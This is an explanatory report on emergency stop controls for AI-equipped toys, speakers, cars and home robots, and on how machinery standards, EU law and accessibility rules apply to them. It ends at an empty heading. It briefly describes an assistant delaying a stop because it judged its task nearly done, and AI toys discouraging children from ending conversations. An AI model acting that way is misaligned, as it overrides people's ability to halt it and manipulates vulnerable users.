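# Emergency shutdown controls on devices with built-in AI: reach, speed and the physical off switch

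## What it means to stop a device that has AI built in

An embedded assistant is an AI system, usually a language model, that talks, records or acts through the device it is built into. Toys, smart speakers, cars and household robots now contain such assistants. A deactivation control is anything a person can use to end the assistant's activity, such as a switch, a button, a spoken command or a tap in an app.

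An emergency shutdown control raises two questions. The first is whether someone who notices the device doing something dangerous can reach the control and work it before harm occurs. The second is whether a hard switch is an adequate way to build the control. A hard switch interrupts the electrical supply with its own contacts, like the switch on an old table lamp. Many devices instead have a soft power button, which only sends a signal to a controller or a piece of software that then shuts the device down.

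A shutdown control can be reliable without being quick to use, or the reverse. A hard switch under a screwed-down battery cover reliably cuts the power, but a frightened parent won't get the cover off in time. A spoken "stop" works from anywhere in the room, but only if the assistant detects it, interprets it correctly and acts on it, and the assistant may be the part that has failed.

### Four devices

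A talking toy is the smallest of the four examples and the one with the most published testing. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a stuffed panda gave the testers a ten-point list of places to find knives in a house, and two other toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. A toy can therefore mislead a child and record everyone in the room.

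What a family can turn off on an AI toy depends on the model. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that users of the Miko 3, a robot for children aged five to ten, can disable its chatbot entirely. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes three listening arrangements among the four toys tested. One toy listened only while the child held down a button. Another waited for a wake word and went on recording for ten seconds after the speaker finished. A third listened all the time, and surprised the researchers by joining in a nearby conversation. The button on the first toy is a hold-to-run control, so letting go stops the function. Saying goodbye is a much weaker control because it relies on the assistant to end the conversation, and two of the four toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving.

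California and New York have taken a blunter approach by suspending sales of certain chatbot toys, California for four years and New York for five. Both laws take effect in early 2027. As Giella describes them, they cover making and selling the toys, so children can keep those they already own, with whatever switch came with them.

The main hazard of a smart speaker is recording, since it has no moving parts to hurt anyone. *AI Is Getting Physical — and the Law Can't Keep Up* (Becher, 2025) notes repeated complaints and lawsuits over Amazon's Alexa devices recording people without consent. A speaker linked to a door lock or a heater can also cause physical harm through that device. Most models have a button that turns off the microphones, and the owner can always unplug the speaker.

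In a car, the assistant answers questions, sets the route and adjusts cabin settings. It can distract the driver at a bad moment, and its mistakes can be more serious if it controls more of the car's functions. The driver can usually end a conversation with a button on the wheel or screen and disable the assistant in a menu. The assistant seldom has its own power switch, so the only one within reach is usually the one for the whole car.

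A walking home robot has the most ways to injure someone, because it is heavy, has powered joints and hands, and can fall. Its controls typically include a power button on the body and a stop command on a handset or in an app. A person whose sleeve is caught in the robot's grip may be able to reach one of these but not the other.

### What each control leaves running

People say they have "turned off" a device after doing any of six things. The differences lie mostly in what carries on afterwards.

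| Action | What it ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Mute | One channel, either the microphone or the loudspeaker | The assistant, the camera, all movement |
| Pause | The current task or sentence | Everything else; the task may resume |
| Standby | Most visible activity | Listening for a wake word, the network connection, timers |
| Off | The assistant and its sensors | A small circuit waiting for the power button |
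| Emergency stop | The hazard | The assistant, if only the motors lose power |
| Unplugging | The mains supply | Everything, if the device has a battery |

Confusing standby with off is the mistake a family is most likely to make. A toy that has finished talking looks the same as one with no power. If it is a model that listens whenever it is on, it can still hear parents discussing their finances nearby. A software setting can also mislead. The Ropet robotic pet has a "Minor Mode" that its maker claims keeps it from taking new photos, but Daily Voice reports that it photographed a PIRG researcher with the mode on.

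Unlike the other five, an emergency stop has a formal definition. It appears in ISO 12100, the general machinery safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The draft revision (ISO, 2025) defines an emergency stop as a function that is started by a single human action and that averts an arising hazard or reduces an existing one. An app can hardly meet the single-action requirement if the user must unlock a phone, find the app and confirm a prompt. A spoken command probably can't meet it either if the assistant answers with "Are you sure?"

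The definition also excludes automatic shutdown, which people often call a kill switch. Becher quotes Neil Sahota, an AI adviser to the United Nations, proposing a switch that would shut a device down automatically when the device starts behaving unsafely. That may be a good idea, but it would be an automatic safeguard because no human action starts it, and a designer would still have to decide where to put the button.

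Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a support page from a maker of motor drives, lists three control functions under IEC 60204, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines: stop, emergency stop and emergency off. A stop ends normal operation, while an emergency stop ends a dangerous process or movement. Emergency off (also called emergency switching off) disconnects the electricity, mainly because the electricity itself is the danger. The electrical manufacturer Eaton points out that the European Union's 2006 machinery directive refers to emergency stops throughout but never to emergency switching off. A hard switch disconnects the power, and whether it also serves as an emergency stop depends on what the machine does when it loses power.

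### Stop categories and the safe state

IEC 60204 sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for a robot arm, and the trade magazine Control Design reports that the American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three.

- Stop category 0 removes the power at once. Someone pulls the plug on a desk fan, and the blades coast to a halt.
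- Stop category 1 uses the power to stop in a controlled way and then removes it. A walking robot lowers itself to the floor, and its motors then go dead.
- Stop category 2 stops in a controlled way and leaves the power on. The robot halts in the kitchen with a pan in its hands and stands there, motors live, holding the pan level.

Category 0 cuts the power soonest but does not always stop the device soonest. A heavy part without a brake keeps moving after the power is cut, and a motor that brakes under power can bring the same part to rest earlier. According to the safety consultants Bumpus and O'Donovan, ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. This is awkward for a robot that stays upright only while its motors have power.

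ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2006), defines a category 0 stop as removing power from the machine actuators, the mechanisms that produce motion, or mechanically disconnecting them from the hazardous parts. The definition doesn't cover the computer, which matters more for AI devices than for lathes. A home robot could have a stop that meets this definition and freezes its arms and legs while the assistant goes on recording the room, talking to a frightened child or sending instructions to the front-door lock. Whoever specifies a stop for such a device therefore has to state which activities it ends, because the category covers only the actuators.

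Any stop should bring the device to a safe state, in which it no longer presents the hazard. A hard switch can be enough on its own only if the device is safe without power, as the talking toy is. A car at motorway speed has to reach a standstill at the side of the road, and the driver needs the steering and brakes until it does. Under ISO's draft rules on interrupted power, machinery must still be able to stop when the supply fails, and devices on which safety depends, such as clamps, cooling and the power-assisted steering of mobile machines, must keep working. Parts that could drop under their own weight need something to hold them or lower them gently.

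### How safety standards divide the work

A standard is a document that a committee of specialists agrees on and a standards body publishes. At ISO, at least 75% of the national member bodies that vote must approve it. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a guide for designers, sets out three types of machinery safety standards.

The type A standard, ISO 12100, contains the basic concepts and the method for assessing risk for all machinery. Type B standards each cover one topic across many machines. A type B1 standard covers a safety aspect such as noise or safe distances, and a type B2 standard covers a kind of safeguard. Type C standards cover a particular machine or group of machines. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives ISO 13850, on emergency stops, as an example of type B2 and ISO 10218-1, on industrial robots,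 as an example of type C.

Where a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence. Machines vary too much for one rule to suit them all, and the people who write a type C standard know the machine, how its users treat it and what accidents it has caused. A type C standard for walking home robots could set its own rule for stopping them, even one that conflicts with ISO 13850. The 2021 guide states explicitly that the existence of a type C standard does not excuse a manufacturer from assessing the risks of its own product.

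Two of the four devices, the smart speaker and the toy that only talks, fit this system badly. ISO's draft defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts "at least one of which moves", which excludes them both. It also defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so recording a family's conversation doesn't count. American product law has a similar gap. Becher writes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall a toy for overheating but not for encouraging an unhealthy attachment. The machinery standards are still the most developed work on stop controls, and a standard for embedded assistants can borrow a great deal from them, but it would need its own list of harms.

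It would also have to choose between prescriptive and performance requirements. A prescriptive requirement specifies the design. For example, the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 requires the part that the operator presses to be red, and any background behind it to be yellow where practicable. A performance requirement specifies the result and leaves the design open, as in "the arm must be at rest within half a second of the press".

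Prescribing the colour of a stop button lets an inspector check it by looking, and a visitor who has never seen the machine knows what the red button is for. Visitors can rely on the colour only if everyone uses the same one, which is a good reason to prescribe it. Prescription works badly where products differ or change quickly, because it can forbid a better design that nobody had thought of. ISO's guide therefore says that type C standards should deal with objectives as far as possible, so as to restrict designers less. But a performance requirement is useful only if there is a clear way to test whether a product meets it. The draft of ISO 12100 requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards". Because it gives no number, two laboratories could disagree about whether a given robot complies.

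"It must have a physical off switch" is a prescriptive requirement. Its intended result is something like "a person nearby can bring the device to its safe state in time, even if the AI has failed". A switch might achieve that on a toy but not on a robot. Whether an off switch is adequate depends on how often having one achieves the intended result.

### Why the stop button comes after safe design and guards

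Under ISO 12100, designers have to work through three ways of making a machine safe, in order. The first is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces hazards through the form of the machine itself. The second is to add safeguards (guards and protective devices) and what ISO calls complementary measures, which include the emergency stop. The third is to provide warnings and instructions for the risks that remain.

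Safe design comes first because it is the only step that can eliminate a hazard, and because it tends to keep working. According to ISO, experience shows that even well-designed safeguards can fail and that users bypass them. A robot arm too light and slow to break a finger stays that way even when its software malfunctions, and a toy without a camera can't take photographs in any mode.

Guards come ahead of the emergency stop for a different reason. They work without anyone having to notice the danger. A microwave oven stops when its door opens, even if the cook has seen nothing wrong. An emergency stop does nothing until a person has recognised the trouble, decided to act and reached the button, and by then the hazard is already there. The draft tells risk assessors to consider whether a situation leads to harm suddenly, quickly or slowly, and a button is almost useless against sudden harm.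 Where the stop cannot work quickly without creating new dangers, or cannot reduce the risk, the draft advises designers to question whether an emergency stop is the best solution. Under ISO's 2006 standard, an emergency stop must not substitute for safeguards.

This ranking assumes that designers can list a machine's hazards in advance, but a language model's behaviour may be too open-ended for such a list. ISO's draft adds the "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the causes of malfunction that designers must consider. The problem is more serious for harm through speech than for physical harm, because caps on weight, speed and grip hold whatever the model outputs, while the closest thing to a guard against harmful speech is a software filter. In two of the toys that PIRG tested in 2026, the filters became less reliable the longer a conversation went on. Common Sense Media (2026),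 which rates media and technology for families, found guardrails in every AI toy it tested but still judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. When guards are that weak, safety depends more on the deactivation control, and the person nearest to it may be a three-year-old who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

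## What existing rules require of an emergency stop

The fullest set of rules on stop controls is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop function. Principles for design*, whose current edition dates from 2015. Its examples come from factories. European manufacturers have a legal reason to follow it. Under the EU's 2006 machinery directive, the authorities assume that a machine that complies with the European edition meets the directive's clause on emergency stops unless someone shows otherwise. ISO calls this a presumption of conformity.

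Most of the requirements are easier to understand if you remember that the person pressing the button is frightened and in a hurry, and may never have used the machine before.

### Pressing without stopping to think

ISO defines an emergency stop as one triggered by a single human action, and also requires that people be able to decide to press it without considering the effects. Someone who wonders whether the robot will drop the kettle if it stops now is losing time that the button is meant to save. The designer therefore has to consider the effects in advance and make the stop safe at every point in the robot's work.

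The machine must then stop "in an appropriate manner", without creating new hazards and without anyone having to do anything more. The designer decides how hard to brake and chooses between stop categories 0 and 1. Control Design recommends category 1, with a gradual slowdown, for loads that could fall over. A walking robot is unstable in much the same way, and a separate standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, is in preparation.

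ISO also allows an emergency stop to reverse a movement, which is what someone with fingers caught in a closing gripper needs, but the standard sets no requirements for how the reversal should work.

### Priority over every other function

The emergency stop must be available at all times and must override all other functions in every operating mode, because danger can arise during cleaning or setting up as easily as during normal work. A home robot would have to stop when someone pressed the button, even while installing an update or carrying out its owner's order. An assistant able to delay the stop because it judged the task nearly finished would break the rule, however good its judgement.

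Despite this priority, the stop must not impair other protective functions. ISO's examples are releasing trapped people and putting out fires. Some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes or the magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece in place, may also have to keep its power. A hard switch that cuts all power could cause a magnetic chuck to release the workpiece.

The requirement "at all times" rules out some controls that look adequate. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), official guidance on the 2006 directive, rejects the "flap stop" found on small bench drills. This is a hinged yellow flap that covers the ordinary start and stop buttons and has a red button on it. Hitting the red button pushes the stop button underneath, but this doesn't work if the flap is left open.

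According to Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?*, a touchscreen interface may not serve as an emergency stop. A touchscreen or phone app can freeze, go dark or show the wrong page.

By default, each emergency stop button stops the whole machine. ISO allows buttons to control smaller zones where stopping everything could create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production, but people must be able to tell at the button which zone it controls, preferably from a pictogram or the button's location. The default suits a household well because a robot with separate buttons for its arms and wheels would force a panicking person to choose between them.

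### Staying stopped

Once someone has pressed the button, the stop must last until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may work on anything that the stop has halted. Resetting must not start the machine, only allow it to be started again.

ISO introduced compulsory manual resetting in the 2006 edition, together with mechanical latching, which holds the button in after the press. Bumpus and O'Donovan describe the usual arrangement, in which the operator twists the button to release it. These rules protect anyone still in danger after the press. For example, the person who pressed the button may have a hand in the mechanism, and a colleague on the far side may see only an idle machine and a start button. For the same reason, the instructions must tell users not to release the button until they have found out why somebody pressed it.

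An assistant can restart in more ways than a lathe can: by a wake word, a timer, a command from an app in another room or an automatic restart after a crash. Under ISO's rule, none of these could undo an emergency stop. Many soft power buttons would also fail the rule, because a second press turns the device back on and frightened people tend to press more than once.

ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, and this applies in homes too. A parent who wants to pull a sock out of a robot's wheels should first disconnect the robot from its power, even if the stop button is already pressed.

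### What the button looks like and where it goes

The red button on a yellow background is one of the few points on which American and international rules agree completely. In Compliance Magazine compares the colour clauses of NFPA 79, IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850 and finds the same requirement in all three. NFPA 79 also reserves the combination for emergency stops. That restriction matters for consumer products, because a decorative red and yellow button on a doll would make the combination a less reliable sign of an emergency stop on other devices.

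The 2015 edition advises against putting any text or symbol on the button or its background. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide to the standard, says that workers speak different languages and someone who can't read the label may hesitate. IDEC expects even people who understand the words to react faster to colour alone. That is plausible, but IDEC offers no measurements to support it, and the argument assumes that people already know the colour code. A factory can teach the code to its staff, but a four-year-old or a visiting grandparent has had no such training.

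The 2006 edition lists the types of control a designer may use: mushroom-shaped buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and, in some cases, foot pedals without a cover. None of them requires precise aim. A person can strike a mushroom button with a palm, and Control Design mentions push bars that work when someone leans on them. The small recessed power button on many consumer devices has to be pressed carefully with a fingertip.

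The 2006 edition requires the button to have "direct opening action", which means that rigid parts connect the button to the electrical contacts, so pressing it forces the contacts apart. A spring might not be strong enough to separate contacts that had stuck together.

IDEC quotes clauses that require a stop device at each operator control station, unless the risk assessment shows it is unnecessary. They also require stop devices at other places the assessment identifies, such as entrances, exits and anywhere people are meant to interact with the machine. The operator and "others who could need to actuate them" must have direct access to the devices. Hand-operated devices should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor.

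A home robot has no operator station and interacts with people wherever it goes, so the clause comes close to requiring a button on the robot's own body. The height range suits home robots less well. A robot dog that stands 40 centimetres tall is too short for a button at 0.6 metres, and a toy spends much of its time on the floor.

A large, reachable button is also easy to press by accident, especially for toddlers. ISO expects designers to prevent this mainly through the button's location, and accepts a protective collar around it only where other measures are impracticable. Under the European Commission's stricter guidance, full collars are unacceptable in principle unless tests show that a particular one is suitable. On a robot that small children can reach, keeping the button accessible conflicts with preventing accidental presses, and a designer may have to accept some false stops.

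### Handsets that may not be connected

Many robots come with a wireless handset. ISO allows an emergency stop button on a detachable or wireless control but still requires at least one that is permanently available on the machine. The manufacturer must also prevent people from confusing active and inactive buttons. To do this, it can use a light that changes the button's colour while the button is active, a cover for inactive buttons, or proper storage for the handset.

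The IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, examined the first of these options in *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019) and distinguished two faults. The light can be on when the button doesn't work, so a person presses the button and nothing happens. The light can also be off when the button works, so a person who needs the button may not try it.

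The IFA considers the first fault worse on a handset. It wants the system to monitor for that fault as reliably as it performs the emergency stop, and to trigger the stop if the light malfunctions. A phone app that still shows a bright red stop button after the Wi-Fi has dropped has this fault. The IFA also treats a handset as a supplement to the fixed buttons, for its operator only. Everyone else relies on the fixed buttons, and in a family that usually includes the children.

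### How reliable the stop must be, and whether a power switch can do the job

According to IDEC, ISO 13850 requires the parts of the control system that carry out the stop to reach at least performance level c or safety integrity level 1, which are grades from two related standards on safety circuits. Performance levels run from a to e, and level c means an average of one to three dangerous failures per million hours, or one in roughly 38 to 114 years of continuous operation. A manufacturer would struggle to demonstrate that reliability for a spoken "stop" that has to pass through a microphone, a speech recogniser and a language model.

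A hard switch avoids most of that chain, and IEC 60204-1 lets one serve as an emergency stop under conditions that the European Commission's guidance reproduces. The operator must have ready access to the switch, and it must be of a type that can safely interrupt the current, including the heavy current of a running motor if there is one. The switch must also be red, and any background behind it must be yellow. The Commission regards this use as an exception and advises manufacturers to fit a normal emergency stop device whenever possible.

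Ensmann (2026) reports that section 9 of DIN EN 60204-1:2026, the German edition of IEC 60204-1, has a new structure. Companies will have to check the emergency-stop designs of new and substantially altered machines against it. The check includes "safe torque off", a function that stops a motor from producing force while the electronics around it can stay on.

### Is ISO 13850 about to change?

ISO reviews its standards every five years. It confirmed the 2015 edition without changes in December 2020 and began the next review in October 2025. By June 2026 the review had reached stage 90.60, when ISO circulates a summary of the review, but ISO had not announced a decision to revise the standard. In August the British standards body BSI still listed the edition as current and under review. The 2015 edition remains current for now, and any new edition would take years to draft and approve.

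### The two exclusions

ISO 13850 applies to all machines except those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk and those that are hand-held or hand-operated.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has nearly the same exceptions and explains the first. An emergency stop may be useless because it would not shorten the stopping time, or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. For example, a car's brake pedal already stops it about as fast as the tyres allow, so a red button on the dashboard would not stop it any sooner.

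A robot manufacturer might make the same argument, claiming that the ordinary power button is just as fast. Even if it were, the household would lose the emergency stop's latch, priority over other functions and familiar colours. The exception depends only on whether an emergency stop would lessen the risk, and those features help it do so.

Hand-held machines are excluded because of another part of the regulation, which requires that the user can start and stop such a machine without letting go of its handles, and that it does not keep running dangerously after the user lets go. An electric drill, for example, stops when the finger leaves the trigger. The exclusion is therefore based on the machine having a hold-to-run control, or something equivalent, that makes a separate emergency stop unnecessary.

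A cuddly robot that a child carries around is hand-held in the everyday sense, but it keeps listening and talking after the child puts it down. A standard for embedded assistants that copied this exclusion without the hold-to-run control would exempt a large share of AI toys for no good reason.

Of the four example devices, only the walking home robot is clearly covered by ISO 13850. The smart speaker and the toy that only talks are not machines as the standard defines them. The car probably comes under the first exclusion, and in any case its assistant is software inside a vehicle with its own safety rules.

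### What the Machinery Regulation demands

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Machines put on the market under the directive before then can still be sold. The regulation's emergency-stop clause is in Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements, and is legally binding, unlike ISO 13850, which is voluntary.

Most of the clause overlaps with ISO 13850. A machine needs one or more emergency stop devices with controls that are clearly identifiable, clearly visible and "quickly accessible". The devices must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The clause also has the same rules on latching and resetting, and the same rule that an emergency stop must not replace other safeguards.

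The annex also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command, even if the power supply or network connection fails. Where products are designed to work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. For example, the stop control on a robot sold as a set with a motorised kitchen lift would have to be able to stop the lift too.

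The regulation also has a separate list of products that must go through a specific conformity assessment procedure, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A stop control that relied on a learning system to recognise a shout might well belong on this list. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to prefer a plain button, which would not be on it.

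### "Quickly accessible" has no number

The European Commission's guidance gives no figure in seconds or metres for "quickly accessible". It explains that "a split-second reaction may be crucial" in an emergency, and that this affects the type, number and location of the controls. It does not specify locations, because they depend on the size and layout of the machine, the number of operators and where the danger zones are.

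The regulation's general clause on controls is no more exact. It requires that people can operate them "without hesitation or loss of time". The regulation sets no maximum distance to the stop button, although it specifies distances elsewhere. For example, where a machine has no defined workstation, Annex III requires the manufacturer to measure its noise one metre from the surface and 1.6 metres above the floor.

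The Commission reasonably leaves location open, because no single distance could suit both a bread slicer and a paper mill. A rule could instead fix the time and let the distance vary, but neither text does. "Quickly accessible" applies to reaching the button, and "as quickly as possible" applies to what happens after it is pressed. No clause requires anyone to add the two times and compare the total with how long a person has before getting hurt. The texts leave that judgement to the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

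### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is unusual in mentioning a stop button for AI itself. Article 14(4)(e), on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This allows a controlled shutdown and does not require a physical switch. Like the machinery rules, it sets no time limit.

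The article covers only high-risk AI systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The second is AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, where the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

A chatbot in a smart speaker normally belongs to neither group. A toy's chatbot could belong to the second only if toy law requires an outside assessment of that toy. Cars are on a part of the product list to which most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. Machinery was originally on the part to which it does apply directly, but the negotiations over the 2026 amendments reopened the question of how the Act and machinery law should fit together.

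Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even where Article 14 applies, it is written for workplaces. It requires providers to supply the system to a "deployer" in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it do so, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A family with a robot has assigned nobody to oversee it, and the person who needs the stop button may be a guest.

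Manufacturers will look to a European standard for the details. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Until a final version is available, each company has to work out for itself what counts as a "similar procedure".

### Standards for service robots

Robots in homes have their own standards. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including those that fetch and carry for people, but excludes robot toys. It deals separately with the emergency stop and the protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers. As a type C standard, it overrides ISO 13850 where the two differ. ISO has been working on a revision that widens the scope to service robots in general.

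In North America, UL 3300 covers consumer and commercial robots used for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. The machinery standards leave out talking devices, which UL 3300 comes closer to covering. Like ISO 13850, UL 3300 is voluntary.

### Which duties reach devices in the home

The Machinery Regulation protects consumers as well as workers, but it excludes much of what people keep at home. It does not apply to motor vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law, or to the systems designed for them. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use, audio and video equipment, and information technology equipment, insofar as the EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them.

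The exclusion of household appliances could matter most for the walking robot. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and one that washes dishes and folds laundry seems much like a household appliance, a term the regulation does not define. If authorities read the term broadly, the device most able to injure someone at home would not legally need an emergency stop, while the same robot in a hotel kitchen would need one.

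| Device | ISO 13850 (voluntary) | Machinery Regulation's stop clause | AI Act's stop clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy that only talks | Does not apply: not a machine | Does not apply: no moving part | Only if toy law requires an outside assessment |
| Smart speaker | Does not apply: not a machine | Does not apply: no moving part, and audio equipment is excluded | Normally does not apply |
| Car assistant | Probably excluded: a stop button would add nothing to the brakes | Excluded: vehicle-approval law | Does not apply directly |
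| Walking home robot | Applies | Uncertain: may be a household appliance | Uncertain: depends on the product law and the 2026 amendments |

A toy that walks or waves its arms meets the regulation's definition of machinery. But the regulation does not apply where a more specific EU law covers the same risks, and the EU has such a law for toys.

None of these rules requires the manufacturer of an ordinary smart speaker to provide an emergency stop. The manufacturer chose to include the microphone button on top and decided what it disconnects.

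## When a control counts as within reach

Whether a stop control is "quickly accessible" depends on every step a person must take to stop the device. They have to know that the control exists, find it, reach it, operate it, and be able to tell that it worked. If they fail at any step, the device may keep running even if the button is thirty centimetres away.

### Five conditions, and devices that fail them

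Users need to know that a control exists, which designers easily overlook because they already know. For example, a smart speaker might shut down only when someone holds two of its buttons for ten seconds. The owner may remember this from the manual, but a babysitter who never saw the manual wouldn't know how to shut the speaker down.

A plush toy with its switch in a zipped pocket on its back fails because the switch is hard to find. Even a parent who knows about the switch has to turn the toy over and feel for it, perhaps in a dark bedroom. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999), revision F of MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard on designing equipment around its users, requires emergency controls to be where people can see and reach them without delay. It also requires hand controls that people must work without looking to have distinctive shapes or be at least 125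 millimetres from their neighbours. Document Center's *MIL-STD-1472 Human Engineering* (2020), a catalogue entry, lists revision H as the current version.

A robot vacuum may have a large, well-marked button on top, but nobody can reach it once the robot has driven under a bed.

Some controls are within reach but hard to operate. A tiny recessed slider may need a fingernail, so someone with arthritis or wet hands could touch it but be unable to move it. Revision F also forbids giving an emergency control a second function, which would rule out the common design where a tap pauses the device and a long press shuts it down.

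When a speaker goes silent at the press of a button, the family can't tell whether it is off or only on standby. Revision F requires feedback showing that the person has operated the control properly, that the system is responding as intended, and when the response is complete. A latching button that stays down shows only that someone pressed it. People can see whether a robot arm is responding and when it has stopped, but a microphone looks the same whether or not it is recording. Someone who is unsure whether the device is off may press a soft power button again and restart it.

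Small failure rates add up across the five steps. If 95% of the visitors who reached each step completed it, about 77% (0.95⁵) would complete all five, and nearly a quarter would fail to stop the device.

### Walking distance and walking time

ISO 13850 does not specify how far apart emergency stop buttons may be, but some standards for particular machines do. Under EN 415-10, the European standard for packaging machines, nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to the nearest stop device, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Leuze. Buttons along a machine can therefore be up to 10 metres apart, because someone halfway between two of them is 5 metres from each.

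Leuze cites a 2018 draft standard, prEN 619, that allows stop controls to be up to 40 metres apart on straight conveyor lines more than 80 metres long, so a worker may have to walk up to 20 metres to reach one. A manufacturer can instead run a pull cord along the machine so that everyone working there has a stop control beside them. The packaging standard, CEN's *Safety of packaging machines* (2014), has been awaiting revision since June 2020, so its 5-metre limit could change.

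The American standard for emergency eyewashes and showers, which rinse chemicals off workers, is ANSI Z358.1, and it limits the time needed to reach them instead. Dentec Safety's *Standards* (2022), a supplier's summary, gives the limit as 10 seconds to the nearest one and says that an average person walking normally covers about 55 feet (17 metres) in that time. That is 1.7 metres per second, a brisk pace. Someone who walks at 0.5 metres per second, as a person with a walking frame might, covers 5 metres in 10 seconds.

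The standard once referred to a specific distance. Enviro Safety Products' *Emergency Face/Eye Wash/Shower Requirements* reproduces an explanation from the ISEA, the trade association that acts as the standard's secretariat. The ISEA removed the distance to emphasize time, and it declines to recommend any conversion from seconds to feet. Suppliers and magazines kept quoting 55 feet, presumably because distance is easier to measure than the time a person takes to cover it.

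Travel time is a better measure of reach than distance when obstacles block the direct path. ISHN's *Lessons from the case files* describes a worker with chemical burns whose nearest shower was at the far end of a catwalk, down some stairs and around the processing tanks. His rescuers used a rinse hose instead, and he died. State investigators concluded that the rescuers would have been more likely to use a shower on the same side of the tanks, and that using one might have saved him.

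A few steps can be too many for someone who cannot see. The US government argued this before the OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations. A company called Bridgeport had an indoor eyewash close to where workers delivered acid outside. Bridgeport argued that a worker needed only five or six steps to reach the door and a few more to reach the eyewash. The government worried that a worker with acid in the eyes might not find the way around the truck and through the door.

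WorkplacePub's *Rounding out your safety program with emergency eyewashes and safety showers* lists conditions that limit obstacles on the way to the equipment. The equipment should be on the same level as the hazard, with at most one step on the way. Any door should open towards the equipment and have no lock that could keep people out. A stop button on a home robot's charging dock, behind a closed utility room door, could fail the same conditions.

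The limits also tighten as the hazard gets worse. OSHA (1996), the US workplace safety regulator, interpreted "within the work area" as 10 feet of unimpeded travel from a corrosive material, unless a physician or other appropriate official had recommended a different distance. That letter is now archived and may no longer be its policy. PHCPPros' *Emergency Showers and Eye/Face Wash Equipment Part III* reproduces a later OSHA letter that cites the 10-second limit from the 1998 edition of the ANSI standard. For strong acids and caustics, that edition puts the eyewash immediately next to the hazard.

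At Dentec's walking pace, a person covers OSHA's 10 feet in about 2 seconds, the packaging standard's 5 metres in 3, and the draft conveyor standard's 20 metres in 12. One wall button could meet the 5-metre limit in most living rooms. Even 2 seconds may be too long if a robot hand is closing on someone's fingers.

### How high, and how hard to press

Once someone is at the device, whether they can reach and operate the control depends on their size and strength. The most usable figures are in the rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which apply to light switches, alarm pulls and other fixed controls in buildings. The rules don't apply to portable devices, but a robot standard could borrow their figures. The U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards* gives a reach range of 15 to 48 inches above the floor and adds advisory ranges for children. The table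 compares these with ISO 13850's range for emergency stops.

| Range | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850, hand-operated stop devices | 60 cm | 170 cm |
| ADA, general | 38 cm | 122 cm |
| ADA advisory, ages 9 to 12 | 41 cm | 112 cm |
| ADA advisory, ages 5 to 8 | 46 cm | 102 cm |
| ADA advisory, ages 3 and 4 | 51 cm | 91 cm |

Nearly the whole top half of ISO's range is above the ADA's maximum height. A button 1.5 metres up, at the neck of a humanoid robot, would satisfy ISO but be out of reach for many wheelchair users. All five ranges overlap only between 60 and 91 centimetres, roughly the height of a kitchen table or worktop.

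These limits also change over time. Corada's *205 and 309 Operable Parts* notes that the 1991 ADA standards allowed a side reach of 54 inches and the 2010 standards reduced it to 48. A product standard that copies the figure needs to cite the edition.

The ADA rules also require that a person be able to operate the control with one hand, without tight grasping, pinching or twisting the wrist, and with no more than 5 pounds of force, which WBDG's *Operable parts of objects* gives as 22.2 newtons. The Access Board suggests testing the control with a closed fist. A person can easily press a mushroom button this way, but not a small recessed power button.

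Many emergency stops release with a twist, which the ADA's rule on twisting seems to forbid. A person with weak hands could stop a robot that has this kind of control but might need help to restart it. That is inconvenient, but much better than being able to start the robot and not stop it.

### How the button's size and position affect the reach

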